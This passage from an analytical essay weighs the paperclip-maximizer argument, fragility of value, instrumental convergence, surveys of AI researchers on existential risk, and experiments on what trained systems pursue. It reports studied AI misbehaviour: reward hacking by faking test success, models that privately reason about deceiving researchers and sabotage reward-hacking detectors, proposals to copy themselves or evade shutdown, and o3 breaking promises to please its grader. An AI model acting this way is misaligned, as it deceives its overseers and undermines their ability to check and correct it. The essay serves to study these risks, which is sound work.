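Theorems about missing attributes are one way to support a broader idea that Yudkowsky called the fragility of value. He argued in 2009 that losing even one component of human values could make the future worthless. For instance, an AI that had learned everything about human happiness except that people get bored might replay a single wonderful experience forever.

An AI's goals might also include everything people care about but give some of it the wrong weight. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that buys ingredients for a restaurant and cooks the meals. Its goals, like the owners', are to serve more meals and satisfy more customers, and it has accurate data on both. But buying cheaper ingredients lets it serve more meals while satisfying fewer customers. If the AI puts too much weight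 on the number of meals, it may sacrifice satisfaction completely.

Cross and colleagues also prove that disastrous values can pass a very strict test of an AI's values. Suppose the test requires the AI to value almost every sampled state of the world nearly as people do. They can always construct values that pass by taking human values and adding a thin spike at the worst possible state, so that the AI prefers that state to all others. The spike covers such a small share of states that the test rarely samples it, but a powerful enough optimizer will find it. They acknowledge that such values aren't "particularly natural" and that their result doesn't show how likely training is to produce them.

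An AI's values can cause a catastrophe only if they are badly wrong about some state the AI can bring about. Suppose the AI's valuation *g* never differs from the human valuation *f* by more than *ε* in any possible state. Let *a* be the state the AI likes best and *b* the state people like best. Then *f*(*a*) ≥ *g*(*a*) − *ε* ≥ *g*(*b*) − *ε* ≥ *f*(*b*) − 2*ε*. People therefore lose at most 2*ε* if the AI brings about *a* instead of *b*, however powerful it is, so values that are only slightly wrong everywhere do little harm. Large errors could easily occur in states unlike anything in training, but it is misleading to describe this as "slightly wrong values lead to disaster".

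Carlsmith examines the usual argument for fragility in his essay *An even deeper atheism*. The argument is that slightly wrong values and correct ones lead to much the same choices in familiar situations, but an AI that optimizes to an extreme searches a far larger range of possibilities, where the two sets of values lead to different choices. The possibility the AI ranks highest may then be no better for people than one picked at random. Carlsmith says this isn't "any kind of airtight argument," because someone still has to explain when and why the choices diverge.

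Carlsmith also worries that the argument proves too much. People's values differ too, and some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of the best possible experience, which Yudkowsky thinks would be worthless. If small differences are fatal under extreme optimization, most people are paperclip maximizers from one another's point of view. Carlsmith doesn't believe this, because he thinks many people, given such power, would create a much better future than one full of paperclips. Yudkowsky could reply that humans share bodies, genes and upbringings that an AI lacks. But the general argument includes none of these factors, so he would need a further argument about how much difference is too much.

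The paperclip example can obscure how much the danger depends on how hard an AI pursues its goals. Paperclips are nothing like what people value, so even mild optimization for them produces a world people would hate. A more realistic example would be an AI that tries to be helpful and honest but has a slightly odd understanding of what those words mean. It is much less clear how hard such an AI would have to pursue its goals before it harmed anyone.

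More recent theoretical work also finds that the danger depends on circumstances. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) finds that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing an imperfect score will cause catastrophe unless designers build an astronomical amount of information into the score. But if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, it finds that a score based on even a little information can leave people better off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats imperfect measures as a real danger, but says that not every such measure becomes harmful and that stronger optimization doesn't always make the outcome worse.

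### Would an intelligent machine maximize anything?

All of these results are about agents that maximize something, so they don't address the other half of Amodei's charge, that AI models needn't pursue their goals in a clean, consequentialist way. People have traditionally expected them to do so because of an argument from coherence. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. Someone could charge it a penny for each swap and keep trading until it ran out of money. Decision theorists have proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, including one that rules out such circular preferences, acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. A superintelligence presumably wouldn't let itself be exploited this way, so, on this argument, it would behave like a maximizer.

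In a 2018 essay, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah objected that this conclusion is almost empty, because any behavior maximizes some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximizes a function that assigns 1 to the history in which it makes exactly those twitches and 0 to every other history. Yet the robot has no interest in resources and no plan to take over the world. The axioms don't imply that an AI cares about a fairly simple feature of the world's future, such as how many paperclips it contains, so an argument for something like a paperclip maximizer has to assume this separately.

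Conversely, Neth argues that if engineers announced that their AI obeyed all the axioms of decision theory, nobody should feel safer, because an AI could obey them all and still kill everyone. Coherence alone is therefore no reason to think an AI is either dangerous or safe.

People who expect consequentialist machines can still make a practical argument. Companies want AI that gets difficult things done, and a system that searches for ways to bring about a result will often do better than one that doesn't. Mowshowitz similarly argues that present models are psychologically complex because this helps them cope with their limitations, and that they will lose this complexity as they overcome those limitations. He may be right, but this is a forecast about technology, and the mathematics of coherence doesn't support it. Training might instead make an AI extremely good at writing software by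 shaping it to think about code, without the AI ever considering whether taking over the world would help it complete the task.

Mowshowitz also denies that the danger requires consequentialism. He says an AI that followed rules or tried to be virtuous would also conclude that it was good to become more powerful. This is much less convincing. Power helps with many virtuous projects, but an AI that sincerely followed a rule against taking control from people would reject some of the most effective ways of gaining power. Mowshowitz allows that an AI would pursue power within its restrictions, so the danger depends on what those restrictions are.

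Even if future AI systems do plan toward outcomes, the argument still needs instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests that thesis by imagining an agent with randomly chosen desires and using decision theory to work out whether rationality makes some choices more likely than others.

He finds that it does. The agent will tend to favor choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its current desires, and choices that give it more options later. To illustrate the last tendency, suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another leads to a room where the agent can choose among nine. If its preferences over the ten outcomes are random, its favorite is behind the second door nine times out of ten.

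Gallow's result supports Bostrom's prediction that agents would try to preserve their goals. But Gallow finds no general tendency toward the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He concludes that instrumental rationality gives at best weak support to the idea that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence. A defender of Bostrom could answer that in the real world, money and computers are among the best ways to keep options open, so agents that tend to favor options would often seek resources too. That seems right, but how often it would happen depends on the agent's situation, including what its designers let it do and how people would respond.

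Random desires are also a poor model of how AI systems get their goals. Developers train these systems on human writing and then reward them for being helpful, which makes some desires far more likely than others. The resulting desires could be better than random ones if the AI comes to care about the people it works with, or worse if training on long, difficult tasks rewards it for gathering resources first.

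## What AI researchers say in surveys and interviews

Amodei and MIRI were both making claims about what other people think when they argued about whether anyone assumes an AI with a single goal. Readers can check what particular authors wrote, but only a small minority of AI researchers write about catastrophic risk, and the only way to find out what the rest believe is to ask them.

Survey results depend on which researchers answer. Most machine learning researchers work on making AI systems more capable or on understanding them better, and many have never thought much about extinction. Safety researchers often chose their field because they already considered the danger serious. A majority opinion in one group is therefore little evidence of what the other group thinks.

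### Agreeing with Russell's paragraph

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the longest-running series of surveys of machine learning researchers and has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, some participants read Stuart Russell's argument about what happens to the variables an objective leaves out, then answered the question "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?"

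AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* received responses from 352 of the 1,634 authors contacted, or about 21 percent. Roughly two thirds of those who answered the question called Russell's problem at least moderately important. In the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which received 738 responses from about 4,271 authors (17 percent), that share rose to 82 percent. In 2022, 4 percent said it was not a real problem, 37 percent called it very important, and 21 percent put it among the most important problems in the field.

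*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported on the much larger 2023 survey, which covered six publication venues instead of two and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 percent. Of those who answered, 54 percent rated the problem very important or among the most important, compared with 58 percent in 2022. Support grew after 2016 but did not grow further between 2022 and 2023.

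Many researchers who think the problem is important don't think it is urgent. In 2022, 40 percent said working on it today was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and 27 percent said it was more valuable. Most also expected it to be harder than other problems.

These answers show that more than a few eccentrics share the worry, but it is hard to tell what people were agreeing with, because the paragraph makes several claims. It says that an AI's utility function may not match human values, which are difficult to pin down, and that any sufficiently capable system will want to keep existing and acquire resources "to succeed in its assigned task." It then makes the mathematical point about neglected variables and ends with a comparison to King Midas and the genie in the lamp. A researcher who had seen many badly chosen scores might well answer "very important" while doubting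 that any machine would resist being switched off.

The paragraph mostly expresses the flawed-measure version of the worry and omits the learned-goal version, so the results can't show how many researchers take the learned-goal version seriously. Critics who think the field still relies on the literal-instruction version can fairly point to the wording of the last line, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

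It is also easier to agree that an argument "points at" an important problem than to endorse each of its steps. Someone can read a paragraph for a minute and agree with it even if they have never used the argument in their own thinking.

### Strange solutions and the pursuit of power

In another question from 2023, between 649 and 667 researchers estimated how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. About 82 percent thought it likely or very likely that some would "find unexpected ways to achieve goals." "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait whose median rating fell below an even chance.

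Respondents seem to readily accept specification gaming but doubt instrumental convergence. Their doubt is more striking because the question was only whether *some* systems would seek power. But an unexpected way of achieving a goal can also be a brilliant chess move, so not everyone who chose the answer about unexpected methods was predicting trouble.

In the journal version of the 2023 results, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that 55 percent of respondents attributed concerns about future risks from AI almost entirely or to a large extent to misunderstandings of AI research. In 2016, AI Impacts asked what the most important misunderstandings were, and 74 people answered. Thirteen said people underestimate how far away general AI is. Eleven mentioned the idea that AI will control people or come into conflict with them, and five blamed poor reporting.

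This supports the complaint that the public has the wrong idea about AI, at least in the opinion of those who build it, but it doesn't show that the paperclip story is responsible. None of AI Impacts' categories for the answers was about machines that follow orders too literally. Five people named the belief that an AI will "go outside its programming." They may have been thinking of rebellious robots in films, but a researcher who dismisses that belief might dismiss the learned-goal version of the story for the same reason.

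Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 participants how much concern various future scenarios deserved. A powerful AI whose goals are "not set right, causing a catastrophe" ranked outside the top five. The spread of false information came first, with 86 percent calling it a substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion. Dangerous groups using AI to make weapons, authoritarian control and economic inequality also ranked higher.

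### What the 5 percent figure means

The most quoted result from these surveys is that the median researcher gives AI a 5 percent chance of causing human extinction or something similarly bad. In 2023, Grace and colleagues randomly gave each participant one of three wordings:

| What the researcher estimated the probability of | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
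| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing the same outcome within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable, yet its median was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for the first. The same thing happened in 2022. AI Impacts suggested then that the difference might be noise, since only about 150 people had answered each question, or that naming a cause had made the outcome easier to imagine. Each question got over four times as many answers in 2023, so noise is now a less convincing explanation. If a few words about losing control can double the median, the exact figure doesn't deserve much weight.

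A researcher who fears engineered diseases or an AI-assisted war would include those risks in their answer too, so the 5 percent figure doesn't measure belief in anything like the paperclip maximizer.

Surveys worded differently have produced different numbers. Grace and colleagues mention a 2022 survey of computational linguists in which 36 percent of respondents found it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Only 327 of a target population of 6,323 took part. In a forecasting study the same year, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among people with a strong record of predicting other events.

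In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked fellows of a leading AI society when they expected superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 67.5 percent said in more than 25 years, 25 percent said never, and 7.5 percent said in 10 to 25 years. Etzioni presented these answers about timing in *MIT Technology Review* as evidence that most experts don't see AI as much of a threat. Stuart Russell, who had answered "more than 25 years," and the political scientist Allan Dafoe protested in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had completely misconstrued Russell's response. Scott Alexander explained on his blog Slate Star Codex the following year that a person can expect AI soon and think it will be safe, or expect it much later and want to start preparing now.

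### The people who didn't answer

About 15 percent of those contacted in 2023 responded. If people worried about extinction were much more likely to respond, the results would exaggerate the field's concern.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, makes a good case in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that selection bias didn't produce the main result. The invitation said only that the topic was the future of AI progress, and participants received $50. About 95 percent of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit in annoyance when extinction came up. The best evidence is that researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent. Campaigning on the subject is unlikely to be why they took part.

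Some bias surely remains. Grace and colleagues found that researchers in industry responded at 61 percent of the base rate, and those with at least 1,000 citations at 69 percent of that rate. The results may underrepresent senior people at the companies building the largest models, although the median estimate for extinction was the same among respondents from industry and academia. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the concern that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

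Self-selection can greatly affect results when organizers do less to limit it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard event, the audience gave a median answer of between 40 and 60 percent to a slightly modified version of the first extinction question.

### How well do they know the arguments?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with safety concepts and their reactions to common arguments and objections. It tried to find out whether researchers reject a worry because it is wrong or because they have met only a poor version of it. Only 21 percent of the experts, about 23 people, had heard of "instrumental convergence."

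An expert could understand instrumental convergence without knowing the term, for example from reading Russell's paragraph, which explains the idea without naming it. Still, if nearly four in five experts don't recognize the name of such a central concept, many of them probably haven't read much of the literature they are being asked to judge.

Field also found that the experts fell into two groups, those who see AI as a tool that people can control and those who see it as an agent that people may be unable to control. The least concerned participants were also the least familiar with the safety concepts. Field reads this as a reason to explain the concepts better, which may be right, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about them. A single survey of 111 people can't show how much of the pattern each explanation accounts for.

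Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI, including the alignment problem and the incentives an AI might have to seek power or avoid shutdown. Five or six months later, 51 percent said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

That is an impressive result for one conversation, and it suggests that many of them had no settled view beforehand. It also makes the interviews less reliable as a measure of opinion, because Gates was presenting the arguments as well as recording reactions to them. Researchers may be more agreeable when talking to someone who cares about the subject than when filling in an anonymous form. Those who gave up their time may also have been unusually curious about it.

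Gates and Collin Burns, a machine learning researcher, then ran a small pilot study on which introductions to AI safety such researchers find convincing. They chose authors at random from three major 2021 conferences and had them rate a set of readings on several measures, including how much they liked and agreed with each one. About 28 people rated each reading. Gates reported that the raters preferred technical pieces written for machine learning researchers, usually by others in the field, to more philosophical ones.

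Readers discussing *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* were surprised that researchers liked the statistician Jacob Steinhardt's essays so much and the safety researcher Ajeya Cotra's so little. Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI was also unpopular, and one commenter wondered how many participants had really spent an hour or more reading something that long. Gates, who co-wrote the study, had also written some of the better-liked material, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking.

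Nobody in the study rated the paperclip story. But Carlsmith's argument is far more careful, and this audience still received it poorly. So dropping the paperclip example may not be enough to persuade machine learning researchers who dislike arguments about hypothetical agents. The participants were judging what they found convincing, and the essay could still be correct.

### Do safety researchers expect a paperclip maximizer?

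*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) comes closest to a direct test among safety researchers. In August 2020, they wrote to 135 researchers at leading organizations in AI safety and governance, including MIRI and Bostrom's institute, as well as some independent researchers. Seventy-five replied (56 percent), a far higher response rate than AI Impacts got from machine learning researchers.

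One survey asked respondents to suppose that an existential catastrophe had happened because of AI, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. In one scenario, taken from *Superintelligence*, a single AI with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes powerful enough to take over the world. Two came from an essay by alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In the first, society hands more and more decisions to AI systems that pursue easily measured targets, and people gradually lose control over society's direction. In the second, training produces AI systems that seek influence for themselves. The remaining two were deliberate misuse of AI and a war made worse by AI.

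The median for each of the five scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 percent, and the median for "other" was 20 percent. (Medians needn't add up to 100.) Christiano's first scenario is a slow, social form of the flawed-measure version, and his second is close to the learned-goal version. Safety researchers as a group took both about as seriously as the sudden takeover, war and misuse. If most of them were worried about something like Bostrom's factory, the sudden takeover should have come out well ahead.

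However, the three scenarios about what AI systems pursue all resemble the paperclip example in some way. Someone who thinks the paperclip story is basically right about goals, but expects many AIs and a slow decline, would have put a lot of probability on Christiano's scenarios. So the results count against the idea that researchers expect one runaway machine, but not against the idea that they worry about AIs with bad goals.

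Medians can also be similar when respondents disagree strongly. In the survey, 96 percent of respondents gave at least one scenario a probability of 10 percent or less. That isn't very surprising, since they had to divide 100 percent among six options, but they didn't all give the low probability to the same scenario.

Clarke and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their survey. Several of the scenarios overlap, and an AI that seized power during a war could fit at least two of them. Their definition of a catastrophe due to AI was also very broad. It covered any that people could have avoided by making different decisions about AI, including cases where they used too little of it. In the discussion below *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, a co-author advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt."

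Safety researchers seem to be much more worried than machine learning researchers overall. A reader who collected estimates of the risk noted that those in *Existential risk from AI survey results*, from a 2021 survey by Rob Bensinger, were notably higher than Carlsmith's estimate at the time. We would expect safety researchers to be more worried if they know more about the danger, but also if they chose the field because they already feared it.

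Few studies look at how safety researchers reason. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts because many opinions in the field exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations. The field's best-known essays may therefore not represent what the whole field thinks. But the interviewer deliberately avoided the details of particular philosophical arguments, so the interviews were not designed to show who relies on which version of the worry about AI.

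Researchers' papers offer some indirect evidence. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) reviewed the reasons that alignment papers give for doing the research and judged the growing autonomy of AI systems to be one of the most prominent. It concluded that superintelligence had clearly influenced the field but was not "fully, or even largely representative of the problem." Researchers don't always state their real motives in papers, though, and one who fears extinction may think it wiser to write about autonomy.

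### Opinion since 2023

Most of these results are old by the standards of AI. Clarke and colleagues asked their questions before ChatGPT was released. The 2023 respondents had used chatbots, but few had worked with AI agents that can carry out long tasks on their own. Using such agents could since have made researchers more worried about the goals AI systems pursue, or less worried if the agents mostly followed instructions.

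AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the survey's 2024 wave under a headline calling advanced AI "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought." In November 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, only 35 percent had told Grace and colleagues that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions differed, and the samples may have too, so the rise may be smaller than it looks, but a real increase in concern is plausible.

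In 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed 350 experts about AI's future. Their top concerns included disruption to jobs, democratic backsliding and AI companies gaining power over the governments meant to regulate them. A person could favor slowing or pausing AI development for any of these reasons and still think the paperclip maximizer was nonsense.

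## Experiments on what trained systems pursue

Researchers can train a system and see what it pursues, a question surveys can't settle. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. They wanted it to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored about 20 percent higher on average than human players. Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, co-wrote the company's account.

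By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind had cataloged about 60 cases of specification gaming, including a program that paused a game of Tetris indefinitely when it was about to lose. The boat race and the catalog both support the flawed-measure version, but they don't show how common the problem is, because people don't submit cases where the score worked as intended.

Langosco and colleagues (2022) tested agents whose score correctly measured the intended goal. The agents played CoinRun, a game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin, and were rewarded for getting the coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agents still handled the obstacles well but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is a small example of the replacement-kettle problem, and it supports the learned-goal version.

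Brown and Young (2026) later studied the same question more systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drive how agents generalize, which suggests that developers may be able to predict some of these mistakes.

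None of these agents tried to gain power. The Tetris program only pressed one of the few buttons it had, though this may look like avoiding its own destruction.

### Given a goal, do language models look for power?

Unlike an agent that races boats, a language model can at least propose to earn money or copy itself to another computer, and developers increasingly give models the tools to do such things. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) investigated whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to adopt instrumental goals like these. It compared models such as OpenAI's o1, which had been trained by reinforcement to solve problems, with models whose developers had used reinforcement mainly to make answers match human preferences. The hypothesis was that the problem-solving models would be more prone to instrumental goals, because training had rewarded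 them for getting results.

InstrumentalEval, a benchmark by He and colleagues, gives a model a task and checks whether its response includes behavior such as copying itself or evading shutdown. In one case, a model whose task was to make money set about copying itself. The researchers took this as a sign of instrumental convergence, which is a fair reading because more copies could make more money.

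But o1 differs from the other models in many ways besides how much reinforcement learning it had, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. Researchers would need to compare copies of a single model from different stages of training. Proposing to copy oneself in a written scenario is also very different from doing it. Because the experimenters supply the goal, the benchmark tests what a model does with a goal, not how it might acquire a bad one. A model that copies itself because someone told it to make money fits the literal-instruction version more closely than the other two.

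### Runaway potatoes

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models would behave like runaway maximizers even when the score discouraged it. They wrote simple text games about eating and harvesting, and had two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, play each game ten times, for 100 steps each time.

In one game, the model has to keep two levels in an imaginary body near their targets. At each step it decides how much of two resources to consume, and both levels also fluctuate at random. The model is told to seek the best rewards, but the reward falls if either level goes too far above or below its target. Both models mostly succeeded when they had one level to manage, but with two they often began well and then consumed far too much of one resource.

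GPT-4o mini failed most dramatically. By step 28, one of its levels was 287 units above the target, so it should have stopped consuming that resource. Instead it consumed 10 units, then 15, 20 and 25, and kept increasing the amount, with a few interruptions. At step 99 it consumed 325, which left the level 10,984 units above the target.

In another game, the model can harvest ten units per step and divide them between two goals. The more it has collected for a goal, the less reward that goal yields, so the best strategy is to keep the totals balanced. Claude 3.5 Haiku did this for a few steps, then gave everything to the first goal and finished with 1,076 units for the first and 154 for the second. A hint that balance was beneficial helped a great deal, but not always. In one game with the hint, GPT-4o mini shifted from a 5–5 split to 4–6, then 3–7, and eventually 0–10, where it stayed until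 the end.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to the paperclip maximizer, and the final totals look similar. However, a real maximizer would have detected that its reward was falling. The sequences 10, 15, 20 and 5–5, 4–6, 3–7 look more like a model continuing a pattern in its own recent output. Pihlakas and Kuriakose consider this explanation, which they call "self-imitation drift." They also suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught the models to maximize by default, and they leave open which explanation is right.

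They also say that the models tended to revert to a single objective. That fits the harvesting game, but in the steps they show from GPT-4o mini's most extreme failure, the other level was never more than 10 units from its target. In their online post about the results, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, they say more cautiously that models "sometimes" neglected one of the objectives.

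None of the three versions fits these results well. Nobody gave a careless order, the score was right, and the models lost their competence instead of using it to pursue another goal. A purchasing system that behaved this way could still bankrupt a company, but the games give no evidence that it would resist being switched off. Pihlakas and Kuriakose published selected failures, not failure rates, and some games went well throughout. Both models are far weaker than those available at the end of 2026.

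### Wrong goals or no goals?

Perhaps capable models will mostly fail in this disorderly way, and the idea of a machine steadily pursuing the wrong goal is a mistake. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure is more common. They gave a model the same task repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and divided its error into two parts:

ERROR = BIAS² + VARIANCE

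A model's error can be split into bias, which is consistent across attempts, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence." It ranges from 0, when the model chooses the same wrong answer every time, to 1, when none of its errors are consistent.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Errors became more incoherent the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. Because harder questions require more reasoning, they also compared a model's answers to the same question. Answers that followed unusually long reasoning were still much more incoherent, although about equally accurate.

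The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but about as coherent or less coherent on the hardest ones. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced their bias much faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the goal before they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

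That would seriously weaken the paperclip example, but their measure doesn't support such a strong conclusion. It is a ratio, so it can rise even when a model's squared bias and variance both fall. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.10 and a variance of 0.10. Its error-incoherence is 50 percent. A larger model with a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.06 has an error-incoherence of 75 percent. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this, but a reader who sees only that larger models are sometimes "more incoherent" could easily think they behave more erratically.

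A more basic difficulty is that a system can give varied answers while pursuing a single goal. The customer-service system that learned to hand out kettles might tell one caller that refunds take months and another that the new kettle is safer. Its replies would vary a lot, but it would still give hardly any refunds. A model's guesses at a difficult chemistry question also reveal little about what it would do if it had a reason to resist shutdown.

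Developers can also reduce variance by averaging several answers to the same question. When Hägele and colleagues did this, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. They point out that averaging is hard to do with actions in the world, which people often can't undo, but they expect other kinds of error correction to help.

Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks with correct answers and believe that the objectives contained no important flaws. Where an objective is flawed, they worry that the resulting bias will come to dominate as models get better at everything else. Their study therefore counts somewhat against the learned-goal version, at least for the models they tested, but gives more reason to worry about the flawed-measure version. They recommend more research on reward hacking and badly specified goals.

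### From cheating to pleasing the grader

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that training a model on a flawed measure can have effects beyond teaching it to cheat. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks where they knew cheating would work. One way to cheat was to make a program stop early and report success, so that it appeared to have passed tests that had never run.

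Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to the tests. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its answers involved private reasoning about how to deceive them. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time, although its training had never rewarded sabotage. The study therefore starts as an example of the flawed-measure version but ends much closer to the learned-goal version.

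When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but it misbehaved 75 to 90 percent less elsewhere. Apparently the model had learned something from the fact that it was breaking the rules, not just from the cheating. This fits Amodei's account of models that slip into humanlike personas better than it fits the idea of a machine with one fixed goal.

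Good behavior may spread in a similar way. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction in realistic situations. They found that the benefits extended beyond the situations used in training.

Accurate rewards can't distinguish a model that aims to help users from one that aims for a high score. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believe about their grader, the automated process that scores them.

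Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. One copy read that the grader prefers one way of writing a loop in Python, while users prefer another. The second copy read the reverse. Both copies then wrote code. The researchers called the model reward-seeking if each copy tended to follow the style it thought the grader preferred.

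The documents had to describe two parties that disagreed, because in earlier trials with only one party, models assumed that everyone else shared that party's preference. One model that Højmark and colleagues had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. Their preferences between users, OpenAI's leadership and European law changed much less, so they weren't just becoming more obedient to authority in general.

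In a second test, about honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, then found that it couldn't finish its task without it. One copy of each version had read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had read the opposite.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
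|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The 87 percent figure is alarming, but the late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents. The 9 percent figure is more informative. The late version usually kept its promises when it thought honesty would earn a reward, even though it also believed the company's leadership wanted the task finished. Its honesty depended on what it thought the grader would reward much more than the early version's did.

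In a shorter account on OpenAI's blog, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asks a late version of o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt suggests that a grader rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should satisfy the grader and answers 4.

Højmark and colleagues also checked their method on models whose tendencies they already knew. They trained three models to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership, respectively, and the method correctly identified each one on short programming tasks. They then tested a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat. The effect of beliefs about the grader on its coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. The effect changed far less in a weaker cheater based on another model. Learning to cheat seems to encourage reward-seeking in some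 models, although a model can also cheat without thinking about rewards, for example by skipping difficult tests out of habit.

The results for o3 may not apply to other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The o3 finding needs this kind of check, but this one was a single person's project for a training course, and OpenAI's reinforcement learning may have been longer or more varied.

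Reward-seeking overlaps with two versions of the worry. It fits the learned-goal version because nobody chose pleasing the grader as a goal. But a reward-seeker does harm where the grader is wrong or absent, and the case of a wrong grader fits the flawed-measure version.

### Why would reward-seeking spread?

If reward-seeking appeared in o3 and not in Olmo, it would help to know what in the training made the difference. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple formula for how quickly a behavior spreads. It applies to a common kind of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts the same task several times and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored above the group's average:

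Δ*θ* = *κη* · *π* · *Ā*

Here *π* is the share of attempts that include the behavior, *Ā* is how far above average those attempts score, *κη* is a constant that depends on the training method, and Δ*θ* is how much the behavior gains from each batch of attempts. A very useful behavior may therefore spread slowly if the model hardly ever tries it. The related formula for reward, with its constant estimated from a single training run, predicted the gains in 318 runs fairly well (correlation 0.79). This result is evidence about rewards in general rather than reward-seeking in particular.

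Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo and three other organizations, offers a broader framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* presents the hypothesis that diversity may be one such pressure, with more diverse reinforcement learning making reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

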